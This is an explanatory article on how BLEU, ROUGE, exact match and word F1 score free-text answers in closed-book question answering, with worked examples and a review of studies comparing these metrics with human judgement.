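# BLEU, ROUGE and free-text answers: what overlap scores miss in closed-book question answering, and how chat tuning shifts precision and recall

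## Closed-book questions, reference answers, and the two kinds of model compared

BLEU, devised for machine translation, and ROUGE, devised for summaries, are automatic scores that count the words and short word sequences a machine's output shares with a human-written text. Developers also use them, along with some simpler related scores, to grade question answering by measuring how closely the wording of a model's answer matches a stored correct answer. This takes little effort and gives the same result every time, but a correct answer can score poorly because it uses different words from the stored one, or many more of them. Language models trained for conversation often write such answers, and the problem is worst when a model answers from memory, with no document whose wording it could copy.

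### Answering without documents

In closed-book question answering, a language model must answer a question using only what it learned in training. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?*, named the task by analogy with a closed-book exam, for which students must memorise the material. They distinguished it from the older tasks of reading comprehension, where the model gets a passage that contains the answer, and open-domain question answering, where it may search a large collection such as Wikipedia, as in an open-book exam.

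In *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?*, Wang, Liu and Zhang (2021) call the input question *q*, the model's output *o*, and the stored answer *g*. The output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), which the evaluator compares with *g*. If *q* is "Where was Dante born?", *g* is "Florence".

The same questions can be asked with or without a supporting document. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad benchmark suite, includes both versions of Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers from Wikipedia. The model sees a Wikipedia passage only in the open-book version, and the target is the same short answer in both.

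Giving a model a document that contains the answer helps a great deal, even when the answer was in its training text. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) tested nanochat, a family of small models whose training text anyone can search. They kept the Natural Questions items whose answers they had found in that text and asked each question twice, once alone and once with about 200 words of the text surrounding the answer. Adding the passage raised the accuracy of the five larger models, which have roughly two billion parameters each, from 20–25 percent to 47–52 percent. Accuracy was also more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty training documents as for answers found in five or fewer.

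Gu and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the stored answer appeared anywhere in it, and called this "exact match". The term usually means that the whole answer must equal the stored one, ignoring case, punctuation and articles. Under that stricter rule, a full sentence almost always fails. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the metrics have the same name.

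Before testing whether their models could answer from memory, Roberts and colleagues trained them further on question–answer pairs from each question set, and Wang and colleagues did the same with a model called BART. BART then got 30 percent of WebQuestions, another set of web queries, right, but 604 of its 609 correct outputs also occurred among the answers in its training pairs. It got only 1.5 percent right on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set where far fewer test answers recur in training. Some of what looked like knowledge of the world was therefore probably memory of the training pairs.

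For scoring, the two settings differ mainly in wording. Stored answers in Natural Questions and SQuAD are pieces of Wikipedia text, which a model given the passage can copy. A closed-book model has to produce the wording itself, and it may give the fact under another name or at another level of detail. Roberts and colleagues expected such mismatches to affect systems with documents too, but less.

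### Why the stored answers are so short

A reference answer is the answer stored with a question, against which a program or a person scores the model's answer. In many question sets it is about two words long. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2024) gives averages of 2.16 words for Natural Questions and 2.46 for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two Wikipedia passages. But the average is 10.98 words for TopiOCQA, which consists of conversations.

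The reference answers are short by design. To build SQuAD, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked paid online workers to write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph and highlight the smallest segment that answered each one. Other workers then picked the shortest span that answered the question. Short answers are easier to evaluate than free text because a program can compare strings. Annotators also disagree less about them, but when Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others', only 77.0 percent matched exactly. Most mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A model writing freely will lose more marks this way than people copying from the same paragraph.

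Later processing made the references shorter still. Natural Questions originally stored a long answer, roughly a paragraph, and a short answer within it. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, built the version that most closed-book work uses. They discarded the documents, kept only questions with a short answer, and dropped every answer of more than five tokens, because long answers tended to look like extracts rather than standard answers. A typical remaining question is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the reference "Zone Improvement Plan".

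A question can have several references, and matching any one of them is usually enough, so "Ringo Starr" is a correct answer to "Who are the members of the Beatles?", as Roberts and colleagues point out. Creators of newer question sets try to allow only one answer per question. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They told question writers to ask "which city" or "which company" instead of "where", since "where" may have several good answers.

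Models, meanwhile, have moved towards answering in sentences. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 chat models short requests and measured how many characters each reply ran beyond a minimal sufficient answer. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only "Jupiter". DeepSeek-v3.2 also gave a bulleted list on the planet's size, mass, composition and Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence.

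The median excess on the 126 factual questions varied widely, from 8.5 characters for GPT-5 to 49.5 for GPT-5.2 and 153.5 for Grok 4 Fast. "The largest planet in our solar system is" takes about 40 characters, so answering in one plain sentence can add roughly that much. Grok 4 Fast's excess is long enough to include extra facts. Many chat models give long answers, but not all do, which matters for any general claim about how chat tuning affects a score.

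### Base models and chat-tuned models

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Given just the question "Where was Dante born?", it may well answer, but it may also continue with more quiz questions, because text like that often does. Evaluators usually prevent this with a few-shot prompt, which puts several example questions with short answers before the real question. The model follows the pattern and gives a short answer, and the evaluator cuts the output off at the end of the line.

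A chat-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer users. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example requests paired with good responses, so it learns to treat a question as something to answer. In preference optimisation, people or a scoring model compare possible responses, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a separate scoring model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains directly on the compared pairs. The user asks a question without giving worked examples, and the model determines the length and form of the reply.

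Comparing a base model with a chat-tuned model tends to change both the training and the prompt. If the base model's prompt includes five examples with two-word answers and the chat-tuned model's prompt includes none, part of the difference in their scores comes from the examples. Giving both models the same prompt is a cleaner test, though a prompt that suits one may handicap the other.

The tuning also varies. Adlakha and colleagues describe training collections that range from 62 language tasks to more than 1,800. One of the models they tested, Flan-T5, had the training questions of Natural Questions and HotpotQA in its collection, so it was trained on the same kind of short answers that the references contain. It follows instructions, but its answers are closer in style to those of the T5 and BART models in the early closed-book experiments than to a chat assistant's.

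### Precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the selected items that are right, and recall is the share of the right items that were selected. If a search returns ten documents, six of them relevant, and the collection holds twelve relevant documents in all, precision is 6/10 and recall is 6/12.

F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

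For the search, F1 is about 0.55. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.55 but an F1 of only 0.18. A long answer can therefore contain everything in the reference and still get a poor F1.

Researchers use "precision" and "recall" at three levels of measurement, and what counts as an "item" depends on the level.

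| Level | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Words | share of the answer's words that appear in the reference | share of the reference's words that appear in the answer |
| Facts | share of the answer's separate factual claims that are true | share of the facts a full answer should contain that the answer states |
| Whole questions | share of correct answers among the questions the model did not decline | share of correct answers among all questions |

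Word precision and word recall are easy to compute, and evaluation software includes them. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (Schwöbel, Vasist and colleagues, 2024), which presents a library built at Amazon, describes word recall as a test of whether the answer contains the reference and word precision as a penalty on verbosity. Neither measure checks whether the rest of the answer is true. Fact precision requires that check, so someone has to split the answer into claims and verify each one. Fact recall is even harder to measure because someone must decide what a full answer should include.

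For whole questions, Wei and colleagues measure "overall correct" and "correct given attempted", which they note are similar to recall and precision, respectively, but not the same. In their 2024 results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had higher precision than GPT-4o but lower recall. Claude declined 35.0 percent of the SimpleQA questions, answered 28.9 percent of the whole set correctly, and was right on 44.5 percent of those it attempted. GPT-4o declined 1.0 percent and answered 38.2 percent of the set correctly, so it was right on less than 39 percent of those it attempted.

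A model can gain at one level and lose at another. If it answers "Jupiter" and then adds three true sentences about the planet, its word precision drops sharply while its fact precision stays perfect. If it is trained to decline when unsure, its precision on attempted questions should rise, but its average word recall can fall because "I don't know" shares no words with any reference. A statement that chat tuning "lowers precision" means little unless we know whether precision was measured on words, facts or attempted questions.

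### One question, four answers

One example shows most of the difficulties. Adlakha and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 "Where are One Direction from?" and gave it relevant passages. The reference answer is "London, England". Answer B below is the first part of the model's reply, which went on to mention Mullingar, a town in Ireland. The other answers are made up for comparison.

| | Answer | Judged against the reference |
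|---|---|---|
| A | London | right |
| B | One Direction are from London, England | right |
| C | Leeds, England | wrong |
| D | One Direction are not from London, England | wrong |

Few readers would hesitate to judge any of these answers. A omits the country, which hardly matters. B gives the reference answer in a full sentence. C has the right length and form, and half the right words, but names the wrong city. D contains the whole reference answer but negates it.

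Three claims about such scores are in dispute. The first is that overlap scores understate the quality of free-text answers, and that people judge far more of the answers correct than the scores suggest. A and B are examples of such answers, though C and D show that the scores can also overstate quality. The second is that a low score on a deliberately hard question set misleads readers about how much a model knows, because the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the metric both lower the score. The third is that chat tuning lowers precision and raises recall, because the tuned model's longer answers include more of the reference but also more material that isn't in it. When precision and recall are measured over words, this is plausible almost from the arithmetic alone. When they are measured over facts or whole questions, it depends on whether the additional material is true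 and how often the tuned model declines to answer.

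## How BLEU and ROUGE turn an answer into a number

BLEU and ROUGE compare texts by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The phrase "from London, England" contains three single words, two bigrams ("from London" and "London England") and one trigram. The two scores divide the number of shared n-grams by different totals and treat length differently.

### How BLEU works

Papineni, Roukos, Ward and Zhu introduced BLEU, the Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, in *BLEU: a method for automatic evaluation of machine translation* (2002). Translation researchers needed a quick way to check whether a change to their system had helped, since human grading could take weeks. Their test sets contained hundreds of sentences, often with several reference translations for each, because two good translators rarely choose the same words.

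BLEU is based on n-gram precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. With simple counting, a useless output can get a perfect score. For example, all seven words of the output "the the the the the the the" occur in the reference "the cat is on the mat", so its single-word precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips each n-gram's count at the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference. "The" occurs twice in this reference, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

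BLEU calculates this precision separately for single words, bigrams, trigrams and 4-grams. *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, by Lee, Li and colleagues, includes an example that shows the steps. The code is part of the Natural Language Toolkit (NLTK), a widely used Python library. The example compares an 18-word output sentence, which begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military", with three references.

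| n-gram length | Clipped matches | n-grams in the output | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 18 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 7 | 16 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 0.27 |

BLEU then combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, multiplying them and taking the fourth root to get 0.50. Precision falls roughly exponentially as the n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single-word precision.

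Precision alone would reward very short outputs. The two-word output "of the" has perfect single-word and bigram precision against the same three references. Measuring recall as well might seem the obvious remedy, but a good translation uses only one of the wordings that the references offer, and it should not contain them all. Papineni and colleagues chose a brevity penalty instead. With c for the length of the output and r for the length of the reference closest to it in length, the full formula is:

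BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

For a 12-word output and a 28-word reference, BLEU's brevity penalty is a factor of exp(1 − 28/12), or 0.26. Overlong outputs have no separate penalty, since the extra words already lower precision.

Finally, BLEU pools its counts over the whole test set. It adds up the matches from all sentences and divides by the total number of n-grams. It also compares total lengths, so one short sentence does not trigger the penalty if others are long enough. The result can differ from the average of the sentence scores. For a pair of sentences in the NLTK documentation, pooling gives 0.592 and averaging gives 0.622. A sentence without any matching 4-gram lowers the pooled score only a little, because other sentences supply some.

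Even excellent translations score far below 1, and the score depends on the number of references. Papineni and colleagues reported that a human translator scored 0.3468 on about 500 sentences with four references each, and 0.2571 with two. In the NLTK example, the 18-word sentence scores 0.50 with three references and 0.41 with only the first. Many papers multiply BLEU by 100, but the result is not a percentage of correct outputs.

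### What goes wrong with a two-word reference

Unlike a set of translated news sentences, a stored answer such as "London, England" is two words long and often has no alternatives, and evaluators may want to score each answer separately. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* warns that single sentences can get very low scores even when they capture most of the meaning, and that BLEU is "by design a corpus-based metric".

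The biggest problem is the geometric mean, which is zero if any of the four precisions is zero. A two-word reference such as "London, England" contains no trigram or 4-gram to match, so even an exact match scores zero on BLEU-4, the standard version, which uses n-grams of one to four words.

Pooling helps only if some references in the question set have at least four words. The average reference in Natural Questions has about two, so every 4-gram match would come from a small minority of questions. The longest replies would also dominate the totals, since one 300-word reply contributes as many words as fifty six-word replies.

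BLEU-1, which uses only single words, avoids the zeros. Here is how it scores the four answers about One Direction, ignoring case and punctuation:

- A, "London", has a precision of 1/1, but it is half as long as the reference. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 2/1), so the score is 0.37.
- B, "One Direction are from London, England", matches on two words of six and gets 0.33.
- C, "Leeds, England", matches on one word of two and gets 0.50.
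- D, "One Direction are not from London, England", matches on two words of seven and gets 0.29.

The wrong answer, C, scores highest. A loses almost two thirds of its score because it leaves out the country, and B loses as much because of four harmless words. C has exactly the right length, so it loses points only for the wrong city. BLEU gives the city no extra weight, even though the question asks for it. Google Cloud notes that leaving out the word "a" lowers the score as much as replacing "NASA" with "ESA".

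BLEU-2, which adds bigrams, gives B 0.26 and D 0.22 because both contain "London England". It gives A and C zero because A has no bigrams and C's only bigram doesn't match the reference.

The choice between pooling and averaging can change which model scores higher. Suppose one model gave answers A and B to two questions with this reference, and another gave C and D. Average BLEU-1 is 0.35 for the first model and 0.39 for the second, so the model with two wrong answers scores higher. Pooled BLEU-1 is 3/7 (0.43) for the first and 3/9 (0.33) for the second. Pooling ranks the models correctly here, mainly because the brevity penalty on "London" disappears when B's length counts towards the total.

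### Smoothing

Developers who want a BLEU-4 score for a single answer usually replace the zeros with small positive numbers, which researchers call smoothing. NLTK offers seven methods from a comparison by Chen and Cherry (2014). The first four work like this:

- Method 1 adds 0.1 to any match count that is zero.
- Method 2 adds 1 to both the matches and the total for every length above single words, whether or not the count is zero.
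- Method 3 counts the first missing length as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth.
- Method 4 also halves the count each time, but starts from a smaller number when the answer is shorter.

Applied to the running example, they give these BLEU-4 scores:

| | A (right) | B (right) | C (wrong) | D (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method 1 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
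| Method 2 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Method 3 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Method 4 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

Methods 1 to 3 put "Leeds, England" first by a wide margin. Smoothing favours short answers because a tenth of a match is a larger share of the n-grams in a two-word answer than in a six-word one. Method 4 corrects for this and puts both right answers ahead of both wrong ones, but A's high score is a side effect of how the code handles one-word answers. Method 4 does not smooth them, and the program then leaves their zeros out of the calculation, which reduces BLEU-4 to BLEU-1.

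Smoothing can also change the scores of answers without zeros. With one reference, the 18-word sentence has matches at all four lengths and scores 0.41 without smoothing. Method 2 raises it to 0.45, and methods 5 and 7, which average each length's matches with those of neighbouring lengths, raise it to 0.49. Someone comparing this score with a published one would need to know the smoothing method as well as the metric.

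### Differences between software packages

Programs also differ in how they treat an n-gram length with no matches when smoothing hasn't been requested. Older versions of NLTK skipped that length, which has the same effect as giving it a precision of 1. In the discussion of *Hotfix/bug on bleu score*, a proposed correction to NLTK, one participant showed that "let go it" scored a perfect 1.0 against the reference "let it go". All three words match, and NLTK ignored the longer n-grams, none of which match. Under the same rule, "Leeds, England" would score 0.84, the fourth root of one half.

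In that discussion, the contributor who proposed the correction wanted the program to follow the 2002 formula and return zero. A maintainer objected that zero is absurd for a short translation that has the right words in the wrong order, such as a two-word Japanese version of "eat the sushi". Both results are bad for single answers, because zero discards the partial match and skipping can score a worse answer above a better one.

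The complaint came up again in NLTK's *A weird edge case for bleu scoring*, where one participant was using BLEU to test chatbots. A maintainer replied that unsmoothed BLEU was never meant for single sentences and advised users to always smooth short ones. The developers nevertheless changed the default. A test in NLTK's *test bleu* now checks that "let go it" scores zero when rounded to four decimal places.

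The score is not exactly zero, though. The program works with logarithms, and zero has none, so Lee and colleagues replace a precision of zero with the smallest ordinary positive number in Python, about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸. After the program takes the fourth root, BLEU-4 can be at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ if one n-gram length has no match, 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵⁴ if two have none, and 1.8 × 10⁻²³¹ if three have none. An answer scores exactly zero only if it shares no word with the reference.

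NLTK also has an optional setting that uses fewer n-gram lengths when an answer has fewer than four words. With this setting, an exact copy of "London, England" gets 1.0 instead of practically zero. But the setting depends only on the answer's length, not the reference's, so the six-word answer B still gets practically zero.

How a program splits text into words can matter just as much on this scale. NLTK's function takes text that the user has already split. If the user splits only at spaces, the reference becomes "London," (with the comma) and "England". "London" without a comma then matches nothing, and A's BLEU-1 falls from 0.37 to zero. If the comma counts as a separate word, the reference has three words, A scores 0.14, and the score of C, the wrong answer, rises to 0.67.

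Papers rarely give all these settings. *TABQAWORLD* (Kwok, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still follows the usual practice of using BLEU to score FeTaQA, a set of questions about tables with free-form answers. Its method raised the model Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 13.89 to 31.78. The paper describes the metric only as "BLEU score", citing the 2002 BLEU paper. The same results table gives this model's accuracy on another question set as 88.89 percent, so a reader could easily take 31.78 to mean that about a third of the free-form answers were right.

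### Two BLEU scores close to zero

*Direct Preference Optimization for Chatbot Fine-Tuning* (Yu, Qiu and Fu, 2026) shows what can happen when zero counts go unnoticed. Yu, Qiu and Fu applied DPO to a seven-billion-parameter model that they call "pre-trained", although its developers had already tuned it for chat. They asked the model 100 questions from the WebGPT Comparisons dataset before and after DPO. Each question comes with two scored answers, and they used the higher-scored one as the reference.

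The average BLEU score was 5.613 × 10⁻⁷⁴ before DPO and 5.317 × 10⁻⁶⁰ after it. Yu and colleagues call both scores extremely low but write that the trained model "performs marginally better". Both scores are effectively zero, so the fact that the second is almost a hundred trillion times the first is no evidence that the answers improved. ROUGE scores for the same answers were higher before DPO.

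Numbers this small very likely come from a program that replaced zero counts with a tiny constant, as NLTK does. But NLTK's default calculation followed by a plain average does not explain them. If every answer lacked a match at one or more of the four lengths, no score could exceed 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷, and neither could the average, but both published figures are larger. If even one of the 100 answers had matches at all four lengths and a very poor score of 0.001, the average would be at least 0.00001, far larger than either figure.

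The paper doesn't specify a BLEU package or smoothing setting, so the exact cause is unconfirmed. Another program may use a different constant. A geometric mean over the 100 answers could also fall in this range, because it would average the exponents of ordinary and near-zero scores, but Yu and colleagues mention only "average scores". Pooling the counts or stating the smoothing method would have made the comparison more informative.

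### How ROUGE works

Lin introduced ROUGE, the Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation, in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2004). A good summary should cover the content that a human summary covers, so Lin divided the matches by the number of n-grams in the reference:

ROUGE-N recall = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts matching single words, and ROUGE-2 counts matching bigrams. Both clip matches as BLEU does, but ROUGE does not combine the scores for different n-gram lengths in a geometric mean, so an answer without a matching bigram gets zero on ROUGE-2 but its ROUGE-1 score is unaffected.

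Recall made sense for the summaries Lin tested because they had set lengths, for example about 10 or about 100 words, so a system could not raise its score by writing more. Chat replies have no set length, and a long enough reply can reach a recall of 1 on almost any two-word reference. Current software therefore usually also reports F1 and precision, which is the same number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the output.

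ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence instead of n-grams of a fixed length. This subsequence is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is its length divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the output. The answer "They come from England, specifically London" contains both reference words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.50. But the words are in the opposite order, so the longest common subsequence has only one word, and the ROUGE-L F1 is 0.25.

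Lin combined recall and precision with a weight β:

F = (1 + β²) × recall × precision / (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1 this is F1. As β grows, the score approaches recall, and Lin's summarisation tests used a very large β. A ROUGE-L "F-score" can therefore be almost pure recall in one paper and an even balance of precision and recall in another.

### Why "ROUGE" alone is ambiguous

The answer "One Direction are from London, England" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 1.00, a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.33, a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.50 and a ROUGE-2 precision of 0.20. A paper could report any of these as "ROUGE". Yu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving nine figures for each model: recall, precision and F1 for each of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. They also repeat the common rule of thumb that BLEU focuses on precision and ROUGE on recall. This fits the original definitions, but a ROUGE F1 score weights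 precision and recall equally.

Programs can also differ in how they treat several references. By default, a JavaScript package on npm, an online library of program code, compares single words and uses "jackknifing", a method from Lin's paper. The package leaves out one reference at a time, takes the best score among the rest, and averages the results. Lin used jackknifing to compare machine summaries fairly with human ones, since a human summary that serves as a reference has one fewer reference to be scored against.

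In question answering, jackknifing can lower the scores of correct answers. Suppose the references are "London, England" and "London", and the model answers "London". Its ROUGE-1 F1 scores against them are 0.67 and 1.00. Taking the best match gives 1.00, which is the right score if either reference is acceptable, while jackknifing averages the two scores and gives 0.83.

An average F1 also differs from the F1 of average recall and average precision. For the four answers about One Direction, average ROUGE-1 recall is 0.75 and average precision is 0.53. The harmonic mean of the two is 0.62, but the average of the four F1 scores is 0.53. Calculating average F1 from a paper's recall and precision columns will therefore often give the wrong value.

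### Exact match and word F1

Exact match, one of two simpler scores used in question answering, gives an answer either 1 or 0, but programs define it differently. In the fmeval library of Schwöbel and colleagues, "quasi-exact match" removes articles and punctuation before comparing answers, while "exact match" compares them without doing so. Under the stricter score, "The Imperial Family." with a full stop would not equal "the Imperial Family".

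Word F1 compares single words, ignoring case, punctuation and articles, so it is nearly the same as ROUGE-1 F1. The two can differ because ROUGE programs usually keep articles, and some reduce words to their stems so that "party" and "parties" match. When a question has several reference answers, evaluators normally take the highest word F1.

An example from fmeval shows how exact match and word F1 score valid answers that are worded differently from the reference. The question is who lives in the imperial palace in Tokyo, and the reference answer is "the Imperial Family". Schwöbel and colleagues give two other valid answers, "the Emperor of Japan" and "the Emperor and their family". Both get zero on exact match. The two answers are about equally good, but word F1 is zero for the first and 0.33 for the second, because only the second shares the word "family" with the reference. Schwöbel and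 colleagues add that most questions in their built-in datasets have unambiguous answers, such as a city, a country or a person's name.

### The four answers scored

The table gives all the main scores for the running example, again ignoring case and punctuation.

| Score | A: London (right) | B: One Direction are from London, England (right) | C: Leeds, England (wrong) | D: One Direction are not from London, England (wrong) |
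|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU-1 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| BLEU-2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-4, no smoothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 and word F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

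No score in the table ranks both right answers above both wrong ones. Exact match and BLEU-4 are the same for all four answers. Recall is the same for A and C, which each contain one of the two reference words, and for B and D, which each contain both. Scores that use bigrams are higher for the two full sentences, including the one that denies the correct answer.

Precision and recall also rank the two right answers in opposite orders. "London" has a precision of 1 and a recall of one half, while the full sentence has a precision of one third and a recall of 1. If a model switched from the one-word answer to the full sentence, its word recall would double and its word precision would fall by two thirds, with no change in the facts it had learned about the band.

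F1 does somewhat better, since A comes first and D last, but B and C tie at 0.50. An evaluator who accepted every answer with a word F1 of at least 0.50 would accept "Leeds, England" along with the two right answers. A higher threshold would exclude Leeds, but also the full sentence with the correct answer.

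## Correct answers that overlap scores mark as wrong

"London" and "One Direction are from London, England" are both right, but both lose marks on most overlap scores. People have to read real answers to find out how often this happens. Two research teams did this in 2023, comparing human judgements with exact match, word F1 and containment, which counts an answer as correct if the reference appears anywhere in it. Neither team tested BLEU or ROUGE, so their results apply only partly to those scores.

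### Human judgement against exact match

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 test questions of NQ-Open, the version of Natural Questions with only short answers. They collected answers from twelve systems, ten of which search Wikipedia and answer from the passages they find. The other two are both InstructGPT, a closed-book model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. One received only the question, and the other first received 64 example questions with their reference answers.

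The twelve systems gave 1,490 distinct answers. Two of the researchers judged each one, using a search engine where necessary, without knowing which system had written it or whether it was a stored reference. They disagreed on 202, and a third person decided those. The team then added every accepted answer to the references and scored the systems again. The table shows the scores for six of the twelve systems, in percent.

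| System | Exact match | Word F1 | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, question only | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |

Every system scored higher under human judgment than under exact match. The ten search systems gained 18 points on average, while InstructGPT gained 42 with examples and 59 without. With 301 questions, an accuracy of around 70 percent has a margin of error of about five points either way, which makes the order of the top few systems uncertain but is far too small to explain a 59-point gap. InstructGPT without examples also got only 14.6 percent exact match on all 3,610 questions, so its low score wasn't peculiar to the sample.

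### Format and knowledge

The two InstructGPT results come from the same model with the same learned facts, so they show how much an exact-match score depends on format. Without examples, people accepted 215 of its answers, and 38 of those (18 percent) matched a reference exactly. With examples, they accepted 228, and 102 of those (45 percent) matched. If the share had stayed at 18 percent, the 13 additional correct answers would have added about two exact matches. The actual increase was 64, so nearly all of it came from wording.

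Human judges found a difference of five correct answers out of 301 questions between EMDR² and InstructGPT prompted without examples. Exact match gave EMDR² credit for four times as many correct answers as InstructGPT.

The examples helped, but exact match still missed 126 of the 228 correct answers. Examples can show a model that the answer should be short, but not which of several names the stored answer uses or whether the question's author wanted a year or a full date.

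### Why correct answers failed to match

Of the 1,490 distinct answers, 493 were correct but matched no reference. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted these by cause.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| List or open-ended question | 20.6% | The United States Postal Service is a government monopoly, but the references omit it |
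| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960", for when the US flag got its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question | 14% together with wrong references | "when does the next episode of iZombie air?" |
| Wrong reference | | For Mexico's largest ethnic group, the reference is "K'iche" and the right answer "Mestizos" |

The first group includes pairs in which one wording has an extra word or two, such as "citizens" and "ordinary citizens". These made up 11.4 percent of all mismatches. Another 10.1 percent were explanations that contained the reference, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" for "1995", and 9.3 percent were alternative names. The group also includes synonyms ("a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world"), differences in punctuation ("s-block" and "s block"), and numerical differences too small to matter ("about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97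 degrees").

Better normalisation would fix only a few of these errors. Exact match already deletes the hyphen in "s-block", but the result, "sblock", doesn't equal "s block". Replacing hyphens with spaces would fix that, and a rule for dates could make "8 September 2010" equal "September 8, 2010".

Adding references would help when an answer uses an alternative name or a different level of detail, or when the existing reference is wrong. Some researchers have collected alternative names automatically from databases of people, places and things, but Kamalloo and colleagues point out that numbers and everyday phrases rarely have entries in them. List questions are harder to fix by adding references. One asks for strict nature reserves in the Philippines, and its six references are far from a complete list. For an open-ended question, such as the one about government monopolies, a complete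 list may not exist.

Regular expressions are text patterns with optional or alternative parts. A pattern for "citizens" with an optional "ordinary" before it matches both "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" anywhere in a sentence. Patterns could repair much of the 31 percent that comes from extra words, explanations and alternative names, if whoever writes them anticipates the variants. Synonyms are easy to miss, and no pattern can determine when "the next episode" airs unless the question has a date. The human judges accepted both February 26 and May 7, 2018 for that question, so some of the human scores are generous.

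Kamalloo and colleagues tested pattern matching on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 older questions with regular expressions as references. They judged 1,872 distinct answers from seven of the systems. Pattern matching gave scores 9.9 points below human judgement on average, compared with 24 points for exact match on NQ-Open. Some of the improvement may come from the question set, which excludes ambiguous and outdated questions.

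### Effects on the ranking of systems

On NQ-Open, exact match underrated some systems more than others, enough to change their ranking. Kamalloo and colleagues compared the metrics' rankings with the human ranking using Kendall's correlation, which counts the pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings get 1, and unrelated ones get about 0. The correlation with human judgement was 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for word F1.

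Exact match reverses the human order in 24 of the 66 possible pairs of the twelve systems, and 17 of those 24 include one of the two InstructGPT settings. With examples, InstructGPT ranks eleventh by exact match and first by human judgment. Without them, it moves from last to joint fourth. Among the ten search systems, exact match reverses only 7 of 45 pairs. It therefore ranked systems that answer in a similar style fairly well, but was poor at comparing them with a model that writes differently.

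On CuratedTREC, pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for the two InstructGPT settings. It also ranked LCCmain2002, a search system from 2002, above both InstructGPT settings, while people ranked it below both.

### Automatic judges and unsupported answers

The team also tested three automatic judges. One was BEM, a small classifier trained by its developers on human-labelled pairs of answers. The other two, InstructGPT and GPT-4, each received the question, a reference and the answer, and had to judge whether the answer was correct.

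Of the 493 correct answers that exact match had missed, BEM still rejected 217, InstructGPT 149 and GPT-4 137. Their rankings were much closer to the human ranking than exact match's was, with correlations of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.79 respectively. List questions remained difficult for all three, and they did little better than exact match on ambiguous questions and questions with wrong reference answers.

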